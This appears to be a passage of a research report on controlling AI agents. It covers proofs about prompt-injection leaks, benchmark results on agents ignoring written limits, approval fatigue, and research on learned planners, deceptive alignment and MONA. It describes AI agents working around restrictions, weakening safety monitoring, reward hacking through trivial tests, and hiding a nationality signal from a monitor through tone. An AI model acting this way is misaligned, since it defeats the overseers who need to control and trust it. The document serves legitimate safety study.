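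The two-state payment monitor described earlier enforces the weaker kind of approval, because it checks only that an approval came before the payment. To enforce the stronger kind, it would have to store the approved amount and account number and compare them with each payment request. Even then, the clerk has to read each request before approving it.

### The 25 verdicts

Dongol applied the framework to 25 small example agents, using the proof checker Isabelle to verify the results. Ten are secure, nine leak, and for six the verdict depends on further conditions. Some of the results, put in terms of an assistant that handles email, are:

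| Design | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor allows one outgoing message, and the plan sends it before reading any email | Secure | No message is left for an injection to use |
| The monitor allows one outgoing message, and the plan sends it after reading an email | Leaks | An injection can use the message first |
| The monitor returns the tools while an old email is still in the model's context | Leaks | The model can still obey the old email |
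| The software marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it | Depends | The marking works only if the model honours it |
| The monitor allows web requests only to one approved address | Secure against two modelled attacks | Another attack can still leak a secret through whether the request goes out |
| A quarantined model drafts replies from emails and private notes, without tags | Leaks | It can copy the notes into a reply that the plan sends |
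| The same, with tags that block private data | Depends | The tags block honest replies too, and a leak remains if the attacker can see refused requests |
| The plan sends one of two public messages, depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks | The choice of message can reveal a private fact |

Many of the secure verdicts cover only the attack in the example. The proofs also apply to simplified agents, so they don't show that any commercial product is secure. The proofs are most useful for finding design mistakes, because each leak comes with a specific attack that engineers can try on a real system.

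An agent that can read email and fetch web pages leaks a private account number, but the same agent with only one of those tools doesn't. This result supports Willison's warning about combinations. A company therefore can't tell whether an assistant is safe by approving each of its tools separately.

### Agents that have no plan

The reference agent runs the real agent's plan, so this method only works if the real agent has one. A free-running agent doesn't, and what it reads is supposed to influence its choices. If it writes to a new supplier after reading an email, there is no fixed list of steps to check against to see whether it would have done so without an injection. Dongol therefore excludes such agents from the framework.

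This difference between types of system is real, but free-running agents can still be controlled in some ways. The payment monitor needs no plan, so the company can still prove that a free-running assistant makes no unapproved payments. It can't use Dongol's method to prove that prompt injection adds nothing to what the assistant would disclose anyway. Even with a fixed plan, the method can't rule out fraudulent payments, because PlanTERS doesn't cover attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything.

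A plan restricts an agent only as far as it narrows down the possible tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. In tests of CaMeL without policies, *The LLMbda Calculus* found two successful attacks on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool. The program was fixed, but whoever wrote the file could choose every call. Comparing the agent with a reference agent wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reference agent would run the same program.

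### Limits in the prompt

A company can also write limits into the model's instructions, such as telling it never to open the payroll folder. This takes almost no effort and lets the model keep all its tools, but it works only if the model complies. ControlBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, gives some idea of how often models comply.

The benchmark has 900 tasks in six categories, such as running unauthorised commands and secretly keeping access to a computer. Each task has a goal, a restriction and an action that the agent should not complete. Li and colleagues gave the tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on the model GPT-5.2 and could use files, shell commands and the web. They placed fake passwords and keys in its workspace as bait. Another model then judged the full record of each run, and could count a run as a failure if the agent did something dangerous before refusing.

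The agent failed to yield in 63% of cases. Li and colleagues then added publicly available "safety skills", which are written instructions for recognising and avoiding unsafe actions, and the failure rate fell to 58%. The rate was 59% with a different version, which learned new instructions from earlier failures and added up to eight relevant ones to the agent's input at the start of each session.

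The instructions helped least in tasks that involved gathering information on internal systems, where the failure rate was 0.93 without them and at least 0.90 with them. Many of these tasks consist of steps that look harmless individually, such as listing files or reading system messages.

The results come from one agent program and one model, which newer models have since overtaken. Li and colleagues chose the tasks to provoke failures, so 0.63 isn't an estimate of how often agents ignore limits in ordinary work. Many of the requests were harmful, so the score partly measures whether the model refuses bad requests. The agent without safety skills also had longer time limits and more retries, so the skills may explain only part of the small difference between the versions.

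In this experiment, adding written instructions left most of the failures in place. The experiment doesn't measure how much better enforced limits would have worked, because none of the three versions had them. To find out, researchers could run the same 900 tasks with an agent that has the original instructions but no access to the passwords or the network, and also count how many ordinary tasks it can still complete.

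## Does working longer without supervision make a system harder to control?

The payment monitor blocks unapproved payments however long the invoice assistant runs. But the assistant can still make mistakes in much of what it is allowed to do, such as matching an invoice to the wrong order. The longer it works before anyone checks, the more of these mistakes it can make and the further each one can spread.

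### Three things called a horizon

Writers use "horizon" to mean the interval between human checks (the autonomy horizon), the length of task a model can finish, or how far into the future a system's goals reach. It is easy to mistake news about one for news about another.

The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they concern the length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

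P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)).

The numbers a and b differ from agent to agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half, where log t = a/b.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement.

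The week is a rough figure. For the January version of its test, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would barely change the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that the tenfold increase in task length from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

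METR warns that its time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can act on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. An agent might take an afternoon to do a job that would take a clerk a week, and the company could check on it every ten minutes or not at all.

How far ahead a system's goals reach is also separate from how long it works without supervision. A thermostat can run for ten years between visits from an engineer, although it responds only to the current temperature. An assistant that plans a year of supplier negotiations could still pause for approval before every email. Developers may be able to train a system to plan less far ahead, but that wouldn't determine how often anyone checks it.

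People choose how long a system works without supervision when they deploy it, and that choice doesn't depend only on what the system can do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were also giving existing models more freedom.

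### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has a chance p of making a serious mistake at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one such mistake in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 2% over 20 steps and 86% over 2,000. To reduce the chance over 2,000 steps to 2%, the developers would need an agent that makes about a hundredth as many mistakes.

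A clerk could try to catch the mistakes by reviewing every action. Reviewing 2,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours, which may be longer than processing the invoices without an assistant.

Real mistakes aren't independent, because later steps build on earlier ones. If the assistant confuses two suppliers with similar names in 2% of its 2,000-step runs, and gets 100 steps wrong each time, the average is still one mistake per thousand steps, but 98% of runs contain no mistakes. Failures become rarer but much worse, and they are harder to find in advance. A tester who tried 20 complete runs would have about a two-in-three chance of missing the problem.

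METR's results show this kind of clustering between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, all six would have agreed on only about 3% of the tasks. An agent that gets something wrong may therefore get it wrong again, so a second run is a weak check on the first.

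The chance of a mistake can also change during a run. Agents sometimes notice and repair their own errors, which lowers the risk. But Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that agents became more likely to expose passwords as harmless notes piled up in their files, so p may rise with n. The formula is a useful warning about long runs, but it can't give the failure rate of any particular agent.

### What can be undone, and how soon anyone notices

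The formula also gives every mistake the same weight, but most of the 2,000 steps are probably searches, calculations and drafts that an employee can correct later. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action that depends on the tool and on how hard it is in practice to undo what it did. Approval doesn't change reversibility, so a payment to a fraudster is just as hard to recover if the clerk signed it off.

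If only 40 of the 2,000 steps are payments, the clerk can review just those in 20 minutes. But a bad payment may result from an error a thousand steps earlier, when the assistant misread the supplier's name. The assistant's own summary may repeat that error, so the clerk has to compare the payment with the original invoice and the protected supplier records.

The damage from an action that people can still repair depends largely on how soon they find out about it. A wrong delivery address does little harm if someone corrects it within the hour, but after a month a dozen shipments may have gone to the wrong warehouse.

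Several incidents in 2026 came to light long after they happened. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension limits what the model can reach, whether or not anyone notices the next mistake sooner.

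In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune (2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that the tip ended up in spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age (2026) in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor.

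A delay like this can include both the time the developer takes to notice and the time it then takes to tell the people affected. Some of the Medicare delay may have been slow reporting, but that made little difference to the government, which could not investigate a breach it hadn't heard about. For control, the delay that matters lasts until someone who can respond learns what happened. It can last months even if the agent works in very short sessions, because submitting a web form takes seconds and people may not examine the result until much later.

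Logs shorten that interval only if the agent can't interfere with them. In October, OpenAI described cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

### What constant review does to reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having people check more often tends to be a self-defeating remedy for a long autonomy horizon, because supervising an automated system weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

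They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator practises less and follows the work less closely. But the operator still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill and awareness matter most. A clerk who has approved the assistant's matches for a year may no longer remember how to resolve a disputed credit note.

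Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than people can read them. They also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests are incomplete.

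Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. They present this as a risk and haven't demonstrated it in a deployed agent. Some of their other evidence is also indirect. They mention early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from checking someone else's payments.

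They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still changing.

Users of Claude Code give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder, a trade publication, reported Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the rates don't show whether users interrupted when it mattered.

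### An experiment on approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Users had been approving 97% of the agent's permission prompts, though most of the requests were probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that people were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A system that is supposed to pause at every step may in practice run for a whole session without stopping.

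Anthropic then had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. They rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which a separate classifier judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

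The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, though some of it could come from differences between people, if those who clicked through prompts quickly also got through more of them.

In this test, the testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both human review and the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

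Anthropic makes the product and was defending a decision to reduce manual approvals. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files or money at risk, so 13.6% may be too low for a clerk responsible for a real bank account. But the gap is large, and other evidence supports the same conclusion. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

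Willison agrees that automated review is better than constant confirmation, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Although a classifier doesn't tire as a human reviewer does, it can't make a long run as safe as a short one, because a long run gives dangerous commands more chances to get through. If the classifier has an independent 89% chance of stopping each dangerous command, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of six gets through.

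### Fewer checks, done better

If people review badly when they review constantly, a company might get more control from fewer checks. Suppose someone checks the assistant's work every k steps, and each check has a chance c of finding a given mistake. A mistake waits half an interval on average for the first check, and may then survive several more. In a long run, the average number of steps before someone finds it is

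k × (1/c − 1/2).

| Steps between checks | Chance that a check finds the mistake | Checks in 2,000 steps | Average steps until someone finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 13.6% | 100 | 137 |
| 200 | 90% | 10 | 122 |
| 200 | 50% | 10 | 300 |

Ten careful checks can therefore find mistakes slightly sooner than a hundred careless ones. The calculation assumes that each reviewer's checks are independent and equally likely to succeed. This favors the careless reviewer, who may miss the same mistake for the same reason each time. It also assumes that the mistake can still be seen and fixed. Nobody has shown that reviewing 200 steps at once would catch 90% of mistakes, and the extra material could make each check harder.

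There is some evidence that people engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different rather than because they saw a danger, but they were at least reading them. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the agent finish a coherent piece of work before the user reviews all the changes together.

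They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, which would let the company estimate c. If the clerk misses several planted errors in an afternoon, the company can give the clerk a break or different work. It could also have the clerk process some invoices unaided each month to keep in practice. These remedies come from research on automation and human attention, and Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested them together on people who supervise agents. They also acknowledge that tracking how carefully employees review is a form of workplace surveillance.

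### Checkpoints, escalation and drafts

Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint from an escalation by what triggers the pause. A checkpoint always occurs at a predetermined step, such as before the agent releases the day's payments, while an escalation occurs when the agent decides that it can't or shouldn't continue alone, perhaps because two contracts conflict.

Checkpoints are easier to audit than escalation and don't depend on the agent's judgement. Escalation saves human attention for unusual cases, but an agent that doesn't recognise its mistake has no reason to ask for help. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog summary of Anthropic's autonomy study, reports that the agent stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agent asked the right questions.

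An outside classifier can trigger the pause instead. Claude Code returns the agent to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, says that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. Most blocked agents find another way to proceed. This greatly reduces the number of prompts, but a higher share of the remaining ones are difficult. Bainbridge's irony applies to these difficult cases if the clerk has got used to an assistant that never needs help.

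Write staging gives people time to catch a mistake before it becomes hard to undo. The agent writes to a draft or pending record, and a separate step makes the change final. For example, the invoice assistant could work unsupervised for twelve hours overnight, preparing payments and leaving them in a queue, and no money would move until the clerk released them at nine. The clerk should approve the exact payments to be sent, for the reasons given under tool approval, and payments must not be released automatically if the clerk is absent.

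Safin and Balta describe how a public-sector organisation chose among these tactics for a system that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. The designers first considered having an expert approve every dispatch. As the classifier became more accurate, they dropped this step and sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. They regarded the emails as reversible because recipients could correct a wrong delivery, so they decided against staging.

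That last judgement seems too relaxed, because whether an action is reversible depends on its contents as well as on the tool. A misdirected receipt is easy to forward to the right person, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a confidential file once the recipient has read it. The example also only illustrates the method. Safin and Balta don't measure how the checkpoint compares with its replacement, and they leave empirical validation to future work.

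### Limits agreed beforehand

Some agents work too fast for any of these pauses to cover most of what they do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of messages an hour. Approving each reply would remove the benefit of having the agent, but a monthly summary might reveal a breach of confidence only after the damage was done. Replies that each look reasonable can also form a harmful pattern.

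Baum and colleagues propose that people do more of the work before the agent starts. The research leader would write down rules, such as never discussing unpublished results with journalists, along with values and conditions for escalation. The agent would follow these instructions, and the leader would later inspect the logs and revise the instructions. This draws on Thomas Sheridan's older account of supervising machines, in which a supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. When the machine is too fast to monitor, the supervisor has to rely more on planning and learning.

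This account is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues identify several points where it can fail. The leader may write the wrong rule, or the system may translate a good rule badly, disobey it, or leave a record that nobody can use to tell what happened. The ControlBench results showed that disobedience is a serious concern when the rule exists only as text. Having a monitor or tool enforce the rule avoids this problem, but this works only for rules that someone can define in terms of the agent's actions.

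A spending limit is one such rule. The company could let the assistant pay no more than €20,000 between checks, with a monitor that tracks the total and resets it only when the clerk has reviewed the payments. The assistant could then run for 20 steps or 20,000 without putting more than €20,000 at risk through its payment tool. A clerk who signs off on the payments without looking at them would remove most of the protection, so the company might set a monthly limit as well. The harm from badly judged emails to suppliers would be harder to limit. The monitor can count the emails, but one might do no harm and the next might lose the company its main supplier.

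## Are learned planners harder to control than planners people can read?

A clerk who approves every email in a year-long negotiation with a supplier may still not see that together they commit the company to a bad contract, because each one can look reasonable on its own. To prevent this, the clerk would have to know the plan behind the emails. A programmer can read and change that plan if the planner is ordinary code, but in a trained network the plan may exist only as patterns in millions of numbers.

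### A planner written in code

A planner needs a goal, a model of how actions change the world, and a way to search possible plans. Suppose the company has €30,000, expects another €25,000 next week, and owes €20,000 to supplier A and €15,000 to supplier B, so it can't pay both this week. Paying A now earns a discount of €400, and paying B late costs €200. A short program can list the possible schedules, calculate the balance after each payment, and choose the cheapest, which is to pay A this week and B next week for a net gain of €200.

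Anyone who can read the program can see why it chose A. If the manager thinks late payment also damages the relationship with B, a programmer can raise the cost of paying B late from €200 to €500, and the program will pay B first. The change takes effect at once and lasts until someone reverses it.

Readable code doesn't make every result predictable. A chess program's goal fits on one line, but nobody can work out the program's next move by reading the code. The written goal may also leave out something important, as it did in the first version of the payment program.

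Many planners are partly written and partly learned. MuZero, a game-playing system, learns a model of the game and searches it using a procedure that people wrote. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on where control resides in agents, describes a similar division in today's language-model agents. The model proposes actions, while ordinary software holds the permissions, the memory format and the rules for stopping or retrying.

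According to the paper, this division is likely to weaken. When developers train agents on the results of long tasks, the model can learn when to stop, what to save and how to recover from an error. This may make the agent more reliable, but an engineer can no longer change a stopping rule by editing one line of code. Permissions can stay outside the model, so the company would keep its payment monitor, but it would have fewer other places to intervene.

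### Goals that training leaves behind

Training adjusts a network's weights until the network scores well, which it may or may not do by planning. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examined what could go wrong if it does plan. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score highly on a goal represented inside it. Good results alone don't show that a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do it.

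A network that is an optimiser has its own goal, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues call the training criterion the base objective and the network's own goal the mesa-objective. In their example, developers reward an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent could learn to look for doors or for red things, and either goal would earn full reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate competently to one of those objects instead of the door.

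An invoice assistant could have the same problem. If developers train it to reduce disputes with suppliers, it might instead learn to reduce the disputes that appear in the company's records. The two goals would lead to the same behavior until the assistant found a way to keep a dispute out of the records.

Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a network learns what its training rewards and pursues it only as a means to a different goal. More training might not reveal the other goal, because the network would keep scoring well. In 2019 this was a theoretical argument, and researchers had no clear example of a trained agent with an internal planner and a goal of its own.

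### Reading a plan inside a network

The best candidate so far for a learned planner is a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the network by reward alone, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of the test levels. It also solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Guez and colleagues deliberately judged the network by its behaviour rather than its inner workings, and concluded that it behaved like a planner.

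In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) later trained a network of the same design, with 1.29 million weights, and examined it with probes. A probe is a simple formula fitted to recordings of many games. It takes the network's activations at one square of the board and predicts what will happen there later, such as which way a box will leave the square. One probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead.

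The network also sometimes walked in a circle before touching any box, although every step carried a small penalty. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers gave it six free steps to compute before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Training had apparently taught it to take extra time to compute before an irreversible move.

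A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so researchers edited the activations to test whether the plan affected the network's behaviour.

| Study | What the researchers tried to change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | The direction of a box, in difficult levels | 49% on average; 82.5% if any workable new direction counts |
| Bush and colleagues, 2025 | The agent's route, from a short path to a longer one | 98.8% when editing the last layer |
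| Bush and colleagues, 2025 | A box's route, from a short path to a longer one | 80.6% when editing the last layer |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | The next move, by editing the planned paths of boxes and the agent | 88% |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the tests differed. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used 200 specially built levels of each kind. As a check, they repeated their edits with random patterns of similar strength, which succeeded 28% of the time for the agent's route and 4% for the box's. The plan therefore influences what the network does.

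*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then showed how to read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. Many channels correspond to a direction, and a high number means a box or the agent on that square will go that way. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

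Taufeeque and colleagues also tested which channels store the plan from one step to the next. When they repeatedly erased what 59 path channels had carried over, the rate of solved levels fell by about 58%. It fell by about 11% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Understanding the mechanism also let them improve the network. When they made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, it solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

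These methods do control a learned planner, but the effect doesn't always last. In the 2024 experiments, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it once the researchers stopped pushing it towards a bad one. They had changed its plan but not how it chose between plans. In the payment program, by contrast, a new cost for lateness affects every later schedule.

The network's preferences are also harder to find than its plans. Training penalised every step, so the network tends to choose short routes, but the path channels don't store a route's length. The network usually chooses a short route because the two ends of its path meet sooner. Researchers used this difference in timing to make the network choose the longer of two routes, but it has no single number for the penalty per step that they could have increased instead.

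### From a puzzle to a large model

Taufeeque and colleagues call the Sokoban network the first clear example of an agent with a mesa-optimiser, but whether it meets the 2019 definition is debatable. In the earlier study, they found no place where the network stored the value of a whole plan, and concluded with low confidence that it didn't search by comparing complete plans. The later study found competition between partial paths, which looks more like a search, but the network's goal is spread across the mechanism that builds and compares those paths. Either way, the studies show that training can produce a planner that nobody programmed.

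They are weaker evidence about whether people could read the plans of a large model. Sokoban is unusually convenient because each square on the board has its own set of activations in the network, and researchers could guess what a plan would contain. A plan to renegotiate a contract has no such layout. Even in this small network, 21 of the 96 channels were still hard to interpret.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately, and Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another game and another network design. But Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, and Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal.

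### Can people safely test a long-term planner?

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, that when people can't read the goal of a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent, testing its behavior instead won't work.

The argument starts with an agent that ranks plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. People can obstruct almost any such goal by switching the agent off or withholding its reward. If the agent can prevent this, a plan that does so may rank above one that doesn't. For example, if an invoice assistant aims to maximise its monthly ratings over ten years, its best plan might be to take control of the rating system, even if no one gave it the goal of escaping human control.

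The next premise is that a capable agent can tell whether it has a real opportunity to escape control. If a test offers no such opportunity, behaving well is the best plan for both safe and dangerous agents, so the test can't distinguish them. If the test offers a real opportunity, a dangerous agent might take it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that the resources needed to build them should be strictly controlled.

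Whether the premise about incentives holds depends on the agent's goal and on what the agent would have to give up to escape. An agent that only has to clear today's invoices has little to gain from a plan that brings results next year. It is also hard to know which systems the premise covers, because a planner can emerge without anyone designing one, as in the Sokoban network, and a system can achieve a goal without planning, as the bottle cap does.

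The premise about tests holds only if the agent can recognise them and would act on that knowledge. Current agents often misbehave even when researchers are watching, as the agent in ControlBench did in 63% of its tasks. This is evidence that tests are still informative, but it doesn't show that they will stay so as agents improve. Tests that examine activations could also reveal what an agent hides by behaving well, if researchers learned to read large models as well as they can the Sokoban network.

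The dilemma is also weaker if the company never gives the agent more opportunities than it had in the test. If an invoice assistant behaved well in a sandbox, the company could keep it there with the same tools. Cohen and colleagues could reply that a sufficiently capable agent might find a way out that the designers overlooked, a possibility that also limits proofs about runtime monitors. So the argument seems strongest for a very capable planner with broad access to the world, and much weaker for one that can act only through a few well-understood tools.

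Their proposed ban would also need a measurable threshold for "sufficiently capable". Agents can now finish some tasks that take a person a week, but task length doesn't measure how far ahead an agent plans or its ability to get around its overseers.

### Training that rewards only the next step

Developers could instead try to train agents that have less reason to make long plans of their own. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want.

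Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step i that maximises

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval of the current action:

rᵢ + Aᵢ.

The approval A reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later, so the agent can still learn to take the first step of a long project, but only if that step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

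Suppose an assistant writes a checklist for matching invoices, then matches the invoices and is graded against that checklist. A strict checklist earns 1.0 from the reviewer, but the assistant then scores only 0.6 on the matching. A lax one earns 0.9 and lets the assistant easily score 1.0 on the matching. Ordinary training, with γ = 1, adds the two scores and so favours the lax checklist by 1.9 to 1.6. MONA doesn't count the later score towards the first step, so it favours the strict checklist by 1.0 to 0.9.

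Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar case with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. The model wrote tests for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code, even though both models received the same feedback at each step.

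In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training never mentioned it, yet scored higher than it could have without using it. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score barely changed.

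The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera with one box and then score twice. An agent that optimised one step at a time didn't learn to do this, and it could still do the task if the approval was reasonably accurate.

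The result depends on approval being a forecast. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of a model made the decision. The hack returned because the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy. A company would make the same mistake if it approved its assistant's emails based on how much money they eventually saved.

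MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the person who gives the approval. If earlier training has already given a model an unwanted goal, MONA only avoids adding a further incentive to pursue it. The two experiments with language models had two steps each, so they provide little evidence about agents that take hundreds of steps.

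With MONA, developers also give up strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts before it proved brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo that move. Losing such strategies seems to matter little for tasks like paying invoices. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

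### Does a written plan give people control?

Today's language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text resembles the readable plan that the Sokoban network lacked. In a plan-then-execute agent, the written plan limits what the agent can do because software enforces it. When an agent runs freely, the text is only evidence of what the model might do next, and how useful that evidence is depends on how closely the text reflects the computation behind the action.

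The loan experiment shows that readable text can still hide what influences a decision. One applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model's summary described this as a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English applicant, it wrote that the figures left very little disposable income and needed careful consideration. The difference in tone passed information about nationality to the next step, and a monitor that read every word didn't detect this.

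An accident in the experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so the model got a higher reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it learned. Misleading text can therefore arise without any pressure to deceive a monitor.

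OpenAI monitors its agents through their written reasoning and has studied what might make this stop working. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and colleagues measured two warning signs: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can shape its written reasoning on request. OpenAI calls the second ability chain-of-thought controllability. A higher score is a bad sign for human control because it means the model has more control over its written reasoning.

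Models that predicted text better before further training, and models with certain architectural changes, reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge both measures are imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

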